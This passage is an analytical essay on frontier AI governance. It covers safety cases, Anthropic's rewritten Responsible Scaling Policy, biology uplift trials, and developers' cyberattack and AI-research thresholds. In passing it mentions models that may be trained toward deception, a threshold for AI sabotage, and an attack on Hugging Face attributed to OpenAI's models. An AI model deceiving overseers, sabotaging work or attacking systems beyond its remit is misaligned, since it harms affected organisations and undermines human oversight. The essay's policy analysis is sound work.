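Feakins and colleagues criticised the template's claim about novel attacks for lacking a supporting argument. The evidence given is that the developer monitors how people use the model and how attacks in general are changing, and has a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This evidence covers what the developer will do once a new attack appears, but the claim is about the risk the model poses.

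To connect them, the developer would have to argue that it would notice a new kind of attack and withdraw the model before serious harm occurred. Goemans and colleagues' own defeaters cast doubt on both parts. The argument fails for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues noted that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks, but that is weak evidence about much stronger models.

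The developer could claim only that it has a credible plan for limiting the harm from novel attacks, which would fit the evidence. This would weaken the overall case, since having a plan doesn't show that there is no unacceptable risk. But people who want limits before training have a similar problem, because nobody can write a specification against an attack method that nobody has thought of.

### Paper safety

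Goemans and colleagues draw the whole template as a single flowchart. Haddon-Cave, who had seen diagrams like this that were yards long, warned nuclear engineers that "there is a false comfort in complexity".

He had learned this from the Nimrod accident. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", and that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the case with proper skill and care (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). For example, the safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the fuselage where the fire broke out.

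Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process without asking whether the argument was any good. The documents gave reasons why the equipment was safe but no analysis of what might make it unsafe. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash, which reported from 2001, had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few workers ever read them, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*.

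The best-known academic critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, questioned using them to certify dangerous systems. Hawkins summarises her main objections:

- Confirmation bias: people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for evidence that supports it and tend to overlook the rest.
- After-the-fact assurance: if engineers write the case when the system is finished, it can no longer influence the design, and they are under pressure to show that the system is safe.
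- Paperwork: the company produces a document to meet a requirement, and nobody uses it to make the system safer.

The second objection applies especially to AI developers who test a model and then decide whether to release it. By the time they write the safety case, they have spent the training budget and have a product to sell. An article in Communications of the ACM also lists testing, after-the-fact verification and formal methods among the methods that can't give enough assurance for complex systems that contain software. The article therefore doesn't support relying on mathematical guarantees either.

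Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil after Piper Alpha, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the cases they receive. But he rejects Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He writes that she gave no source for it and that the published North Sea figures don't support it. He also cites a 2003 review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way.

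This reply should only partly reassure AI developers, because the benefits came under a regulator that could reject a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases themselves, also concede in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that there is little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort. They think the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

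Hawkins proposes a remedy that developers could adopt without waiting for a regulator. After each step of the argument, the writers look for reasons it might be wrong before moving to the next. They look for direct evidence against the claim and for reasons to doubt that the evidence offered supports it. In the cyber example, if the model solved most of the exploitation challenges, that would be direct evidence against the inability claim. If the challenges turned out to be much harder than real break-ins, the developer could no longer rely on the model's low scores, though the model might still not be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues already include some objections of this kind, called defeaters, but they leave several unanswered, and a company in a hurry could do the same.

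Some of the people who worked on the template have also looked beyond the finished model. According to Feakins and colleagues, *Safety cases: A scalable approach to frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, 2025) links the safety case to a wider risk assessment, with steps during development as well as before release. It also lists open problems, including how far current training methods encourage models to deceive.

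So the after-the-fact objection applies more to the 2024 template than to the whole approach. Feakins and colleagues still find the treatment of development too brief. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that a more capable system needs a safer organisation around it.

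### Greenblatt's objection

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that researchers who have to write a safety case explaining why a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. He expects the effect to be stronger because the company probably wouldn't stop if they couldn't make the case, and would want the document to make the company look good.

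He would have companies publish risk reports. Each report would gather the evidence for and against serious risk, including security incidents, cases of bad behaviour by models, and interviews with staff, and would list any risks the company can't rule out. It wouldn't have to conclude that the model was safe. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and check what the company had removed before publication.

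Greenblatt considers a strong objection to his own proposal. A company can avoid looking for bad evidence or hide what it finds, so the evidence will often be sparse. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if the company has to prove safety, but a reason to carry on if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to prove safety, but he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would be enough to stop them. One reader of the post was sceptical of the proposal because renaming the document would do little to change what its writers are willing to say about extreme dangers.

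Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is objecting to safety cases written at the end of development, not to the through-life kind they recommend. Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" was similar in spirit to Greenblatt's, although Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

Anthropic has since moved somewhat toward Greenblatt's position. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the third version of the company's policy, describes the company's first risk report, a 104-page document that informs release decisions but doesn't automatically block a release. The commentary points out that the report leaves out several risks and proposes adding a section to explain why. A safety case would have the same gap, since Goemans and colleagues also require developers to justify their list of risk models.

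More fundamentally, Greenblatt doubts that a company would act on a bad result. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he estimates that if companies build, within four years, AI that outperforms the top human experts, there is a less than 20 per cent chance that they can show its existential risk is very low. By "very low" he means something like 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. He doesn't expect any company to hold back just because it can't show this, since a pause long enough to fix the problem could last many years and destroy the company's position. He worries that some researchers are designing tests that would support a safety case if the model passed, but wouldn't change what anyone does if it failed.

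If one developer is notably more responsible than its rivals, he would often prefer it to continue rather than hold back, because it could use its own powerful models to reduce the danger from theirs. On that view, a threshold could make things worse if it stops only the developers who respect it.

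## The case against fixed limits

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and largely gave up on setting safeguards in advance. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies, so he was arguing partly against his own earlier views. Among other opponents of fixed limits, some think that safety depends on where and how people use a model, and others think that defenders need the skills a limit would forbid.

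### Karnofsky's grey zone

Karnofsky argues that a binding promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, when money is at stake, but only if the company has foreseen the future well. Otherwise, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing. He had come to think that good promises about AI were much harder to write than he once believed.

Karnofsky saw the drawbacks of fixed limits at Anthropic. The company's old policy called for stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters, and staff put a lot of work into a few measures, such as limiting how much data could leave the network. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that Anthropic had neglected duller security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

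The higher levels caused a different problem because they seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky didn't think the company could achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over the threshold could badly damage the company. He didn't think staff had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt pressure to find that a model lacked the relevant ability.

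Karnofsky still believes in public goals, as long as they are ambitious and achievable. He credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build filters that are hard to trick into allowing help with biological weapons. Building them took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy.

He also came to doubt that a single line separates safe models from dangerous ones. In 2023 he had pictured a model crossing a threshold, which would give its developer evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. Anthropic instead encountered a wide grey zone in which nobody could make a good case that the risk was low or a convincing case that it was high.

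His example is the set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic's first risk report shows how unclear the evidence was. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, but it gave the 63 per cent a margin of 13 points either way. The true ratio could therefore be between about 2 and 3, on either side of the threshold. All the participants also made critical errors.

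### The trial of novices in a laboratory

Nine months after the safeguards went live, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, and that results from a well-funded randomised trial were due soon. He didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which came out within days of his post and had funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to.

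In one study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, as did five in the internet-only group.

The trial had too few successes to settle much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate seen in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may have helped somewhat, since participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a pooled estimate made afterwards, the improvement on a typical task was 1.4 times, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes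 both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

Tests on computers gave a clearer answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent when they had AI. Difficulties that such tests leave out, like handling cells without contaminating them, may have held back the laboratory participants. Both those with AI and those without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants with AI may also have used it badly, since 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image.

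Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, according to an article by one of its organisers (METR, 2026). If a company waited for such a result before each release, the result would always be about an old model. Even a clear result might not settle the policy question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. How bad that is depends on how likely an outbreak was to begin with.

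The grey zone, where test results don't settle whether a model is dangerous, may be narrower for cyberattack than for biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* explains that a low score on a biology test is reassuring, but a high score is "highly ambiguous", since a model may know a lot of virology without being much use to an amateur in a laboratory. In a hacking test, the model does the work itself, so if it breaks into a realistic practice network, the testers have seen the skill they were worried about. They still don't know how much damage attackers could do with such skills, or how well safeguards would restrain them.

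### From safety levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made Karnofsky's view company policy. Earlier versions had grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but now considered it "overly rigid" to list controls for future models. Instead, the new policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make for each threshold. For known types of weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the model. The developer chooses the evidence and the safeguards.

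Anthropic had already moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped specifying tests in advance and began requiring a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It had found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve beforehand.

The strong arguments are mostly recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone, partly because it doesn't want to stop while its competitors continue. It does promise to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it may change. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable,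 and removed its references to cyber operations without giving a reason.

Anthropic (2026) defended the change but credited the old policy with pushing the company to build better safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. It said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, and that its own uncertainty had weakened its case for asking others to act.

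### The critics' answer

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gives the fullest reply in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks it was better for Anthropic to drop its promises openly than to break them quietly. But he argues that, for outsiders, the point of fixed levels was to bind the company, so that it would have to act even when acting was expensive, or admit that it hadn't. An argument can't bind the company if the company also judges it. If a release matters enough, somebody will write a case for it that the company finds convincing. Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy has no gate before release, and that outsiders have little reason for confidence in a developer that can't name any red line.

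He also objects on grounds of trust, because people had joined or supported Anthropic believing it would pause. In Mowshowitz's first article on the change, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agrees. Thomas thinks the new policy is better because sensible thresholds are extremely hard to specify years ahead. But he says that many employees, himself included, showed poor judgement in making the old commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

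Mowshowitz also reports that Chris Painter of METR worried about "frog-boiling", where danger could increase a little with each model and, without a tripwire, never set off an alarm.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause was likely. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used an escape clause to proceed anyway, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. They write that Anthropic is currently "grading its own homework", and they think it could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level.

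The first results under the new policy support both sides. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI that automates research and found that a survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. MCNAIR reviewed a later judgement that the model Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon, and found that most of the case depended on human testing that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Anthropic had accepted both arguments, but outsiders could find these weaknesses because the company had published its reasoning.

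The August 2026 risk report was more candid than a document written to prove safety might have been. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. This disclosure fits Karnofsky's prediction that it would be easier to be honest in a report that couldn't force the company to stop. It also shows what can go wrong when a company relies on safeguards around a capable model.

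### Who should lose in the grey zone

People who want earlier limits can accept nearly all of Karnofsky's claims about the evidence and still reject his conclusion. If nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, a rule must set a default. Stuart Russell would have the developer wait, because the developer wants to expose everyone else to the risk. Anthropic chose caution in May 2025, when that meant adding filters, a manageable burden. At higher levels caution might mean stopping, and Anthropic declined to commit to it there in advance.

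The cyberattack limit in the earlier example also avoids part of the problem, because testers can check whether a model has taken over a practice network without first agreeing on how dangerous it is. The limit may be set at the wrong level, which Karnofsky would say is how a company ends up bound to a bad promise, but the company can correct it before the next model through a process that outsiders can watch.

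Two of the disagreements are factual: how wide the grey zone is for each danger, and whether companies reason more honestly when a bad result doesn't oblige them to stop. More trials and more published risk reports could narrow both, but trials won't settle who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for a given cost to the business, while Russell would put the burden on the developer.

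### Safety depends on the setting

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They think that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on where and how people will use it.

Some critics of fixed limits use phishing as their main example. In phishing, an attacker sends an email to trick somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline at work. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model that wrote the email never receives. To be sure of never helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Biology raises the same difficulty, because most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are also ones that ordinary biologists ask.

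Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences downstream, where attackers try to use what the model has produced. For example, email scanners and lists of known malicious sites stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They still want testers to attack models before release, but as an early warning to defenders, since any model can be misused. They also want outsiders to run these tests. A developer has a reason not to build the best possible hacking tool around its own model, because it may learn that the model is dangerous in a way it can't fix.

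The essay is mainly about misuse and allows exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Fixed limits can be defended further, because they don't depend on the model judging anybody's intentions. The phishing example shows that a model can't reliably tell good requests from bad ones, which is a serious problem for trained refusals. But if a model can't find zero-days, it can't find them for a criminal, whatever the criminal claims. The drawback is that it can't find them for a security team either.

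Phishing is also a favourable example, because email providers have had decades to build their defences. Anthropic's risk report prioritises biological weapons partly because defences against them are harder to build than cyberdefences. Even in cybersecurity, the essay relies on older evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cited work they had contributed to, which found, two years before Mythos Preview, that openly released models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws.

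The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is evidence for both sides. The setting clearly mattered, since better isolation would have prevented the attack. But Hugging Face was "downstream" of an unreleased product and had no particular reason to expect an attack. Khlaaf also thinks that safety depends on use, but concludes that the developer should have to define that use in advance.

How often defenders can catch an attack after it leaves the model is a factual question whose answer differs for email, software and disease, but who should pay for the defences is a moral one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and say that developers morally ought to bear some of it, although no law requires them to. A limit on the model would shift more of the burden to the developer, and to customers who would have used the missing skill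 for good purposes.

### Defenders need the same skills

A model that is bad at cyberattack will usually be worse at defence too, because both begin with finding software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, after long debate, people in cybersecurity have generally concluded that the world is better off if everyone has offensive tools than if only attackers do.

Mythos Preview is the best example for this argument. Mundakkal (2026), in *Mythos, Measured*, written for the technology company Hexaware, reports that Anthropic gave 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to the model, and that Mozilla made 271 fixes in one version of its Firefox browser after a single evaluation with it. We can't tell from the number of fixes how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used. Still, a developer bound by the cyberattack limit described earlier would probably have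 had to withhold the model, and Mozilla would have had to find those flaws some other way.

Supporters of gradual release want developers to start with a few trusted users, watch what happens, strengthen the safeguards and then let more people in. This gives defenders a head start, and the developer learns things that it couldn't learn in a laboratory. In the trial of novices, for example, people used the models quite differently from the way benchmarks do. Misuse is also easier to study once it happens. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, included several real cases in which scientific researchers had used its models for that purpose.

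Finding a flaw protects a machine only after its owner installs the repair. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect that some old banking and airline systems won't be repaired fast enough, and that constant hacks may continue for a few years before continuous patching becomes normal. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, thinks Mythos helps attackers more than defenders for now.

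A longer head start helps most where owners are already able to patch their machines. Suppose that a quarter of vulnerable machines are too old to repair, and that the owners of the rest fix half of their remaining unpatched machines each month. After a three-month head start, about 34 per cent are still open to attack. Doubling the head start to six months only reduces this to about 26 per cent, because nearly all the machines left by then are the old ones.

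Some defenders also don't get the head start. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, warns that restricted access creates an asymmetry and urges India to update or replace its older systems. A hospital or small country outside the first group given access may face attackers with similar tools before it has any of its own.

Those who want earlier limits also point out that gradual release works only if the developer can reverse a release. METR proposes running large trials twice a year and adjusting safeguards afterwards, but only on the condition of reversibility, which open-weight releases don't meet. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good ones take months to build. Developers who learn from use may learn only after somebody has tried to do harm, and if that harm is a pandemic, even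 the first attempt could do far too much damage.

Researchers can measure how quickly owners patch their machines and whether defenders find the important flaws first. Software as a whole could become safer even if the transition seriously harms some people. Companies with early access would receive much of the benefit, while many of the losses would fall on organisations that can't replace their old systems and had no say in when the model came out.

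## Can a dangerous capability be defined in advance?

A limit on hacking ability is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, whether the developer wants to stay below the limit or plans to add safeguards once its model passes it. The leading developers have all written thresholds for a few shared dangers, but they word them very differently, and one has no threshold for cyberattack.

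### Four companies on cyberattack

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyberattack capability. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems set up to resist attack) or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At Critical, it promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level.

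Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for cyberattack, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the threshold in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) if it materially helps a moderately skilled attacker, enough for them to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use.

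Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattack by the model's users. Anthropic gives no specific reason, but says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it deals with other risks elsewhere. Anthropic had no cyberattack threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, even though the model could find thousands of zero-days. The company restricted access to the model anyway, but outsiders couldn't have predicted that from the policy.

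| Developer and level | What somebody would have to measure | Words that leave room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Whether the model completes whole attacks on defended practice networks, and whether that removes a real bottleneck for attackers | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | How many well-defended, up-to-date systems the model can break into unaided, through flaws nobody had reported | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel" |
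| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The damage attackers would do with the model, minus the damage they would do without generative AI | "sufficient", "high impact", "severe" |
| Amazon, critical threshold | How many new flaws moderately skilled people find and use with the model and without it | "material", "moderately skilled", "high-value" |
| Anthropic | No threshold | |

OpenAI's Critical level is the closest of these to something testers could check, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on "many". Read literally, "all severity levels" would also exempt a model that found only the most severe flaws, which can't be what OpenAI meant. For the High level, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the word "automating" because a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them, which would also be frightening.

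In 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) repeated the 2025 definition and said the company could not rule out that Astra met it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, but described it as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version dropped the severity levels, replaced "critical systems" with "well-protected systems", and might allow some human help. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for a general audience, but a lawyer or an auditor could reach different verdicts under the two versions. Both versions also use the imprecise word "many".

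Under Google's definition, testers can't tell whether uplift is "sufficient" until someone has estimated the harm it would lead to. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Both companies also set more exact levels for their own tests. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have crossed the line, but its framework doesn't list them. A group of company leaders then decides using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before it reaches the real threshold. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google finds that it is still far from the real one and poses acceptable risk, Google may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert threshold was badly placed, but outsiders can't tell whether Google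 is correcting a mistake or making an excuse unless they see the numbers.

Other developers have been more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scenario from Meta in which a model takes over a company-sized network from start to finish without human help. The network has every available update and requires a second proof of identity at login. Testers could build a network like that and check whether a model can take it over.

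It is also easier to notice when a company drops a specific threshold than a vague one. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

### From acceptable harm to a limit on the model

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, while a risk threshold is defined by how much harm, at what probability, is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

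A risk threshold specifies both a severity of harm and the highest acceptable probability of it, and OpenAI has set only the severity. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer could get from one kind of threshold to the other. Suppose the developer decides that its model may add at most $1 billion a year to the damage from break-ins at medium-sized companies. The expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per success.

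| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$200 million** | **$900 million** |

The model adds $700 million a year, so it stays within the limit. The developer works backward from the limit to find the capability threshold. Total damage can reach $1.2 billion, or 1,200 successful break-ins, before it exceeds the limit. Attackers make 30,000 attempts a year with the model, so the limit corresponds to a success rate of 4 per cent. If tests suggest that attackers using the model would exceed that rate, the developer has to act.

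The 4 per cent limit depends heavily on a guess, because nobody knows how many more attempts attackers would make once a model did most of the work. If attempts stayed at 10 a year, the limit on the success rate would be 8 per cent. If they rose to 60, it would fall to about 1.3 per cent, which is lower than the 2 per cent that attackers manage without the model. A model could then break the risk limit by making attempts easier, even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed, and a test of how well the model hacks would not detect this.

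Rare disasters make a numerical limit even harder to apply. If the model also raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack on a power grid by one percentage point, that alone would add $1 billion in expected damage and use up the whole allowance. No test could measure that increase for an event that has never happened. Goemans and colleagues left numerical risk limits out of their template for similar reasons.

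The developer must still convert a success rate against real companies into a score on practice networks, which may be easier or harder to break into. The conversion also goes out of date. If companies start installing updates twice as fast, the same model will do less damage, and the developer could reasonably allow a higher score.

Writing down the calculation is still useful despite this uncertainty, because critics can see that the number of attempts matters more than anyone might have guessed and look for evidence about it. A developer that writes only "significant uplift" has also made some guess about attackers, but nobody can check it.

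A developer also has to choose what to compare the model with. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. Because these comparisons are fixed, they include increases that build up over several models. Suppose each new model adds $400 million a year in damage compared with its predecessor. Each stays well below a $1 billion limit when measured against the previous model, but by the third the total increase is $1.2 billion. A fixed comparison therefore partly addresses Chris Painter's worry about danger that grows a little with every model.

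OpenAI and Google allow themselves to consider competitors' releases when deciding which safeguards are enough. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards.

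### Why governments count operations

Because capability is hard to define, lawmakers have often used training computation as a stand-in. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California law sets one of 10²⁶.

A developer can estimate how much computation training will take before it spends anything. The usual kind of language model needs roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and one with 600 billion parameters trained on 28 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶. When developers use similar methods, models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable in general. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high computation threshold spares small companies and universities.

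The number of operations used in training doesn't measure what a model learned. A company could use 10²⁵ operations to train either a model of protein structures or one that writes and attacks software. The number has also become a worse guide to general ability. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the skill with a fraction of the computation. Or it can let a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

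Computation therefore works better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 policy used it this way. The policy called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. If such a trigger is too low, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, but with a ban at the same level it would lose a harmless model.

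### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of whether a number solves the problem. The danger is that AI systems might speed up the development of better AI systems, which would then speed up development further, until people could no longer keep up with the risks. Anthropic first set a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. By February 2026 it was finding the threshold hard to apply. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

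The rewritten policy of that month referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that models were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. Twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress, because the easiest discoveries may already have been made. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of improvement.

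Under the July version, Anthropic can cross the threshold in either of two ways. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" models' overall abilities to improve at twice the normal rate. For the normal rate, it uses both the pace it would expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.
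- Automated research or engineering must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to, say, more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which multiplies effective scale by 9. At twice that rate, one year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

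In July Anthropic also had to settle a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI tools double the pace of progress but a chip shortage halves it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, because the pace might then just stay the same. By then it had changed the definition twice in five months, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

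On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

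METR's estimate resembles the doubling in the policy but doesn't quite match it. METR measured well-specified tasks, and models might be improving more slowly at vaguer work. Its comparison period also runs to October 2025, by which time AI tools may already have been speeding up the research. A baseline without those tools might be slower, which would make the acceleration larger. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether anyone has observed the doubling.

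The word "expect" let Anthropic act without settling this. That is an advantage when a danger could grow quickly, because a company that waits for proof of runaway progress may get it too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a test result. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

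A rate of progress also describes a company rather than any one model. Under the July policy, Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold because of what it expects from future models, it isn't obvious which current model, if any, the rule applies to.

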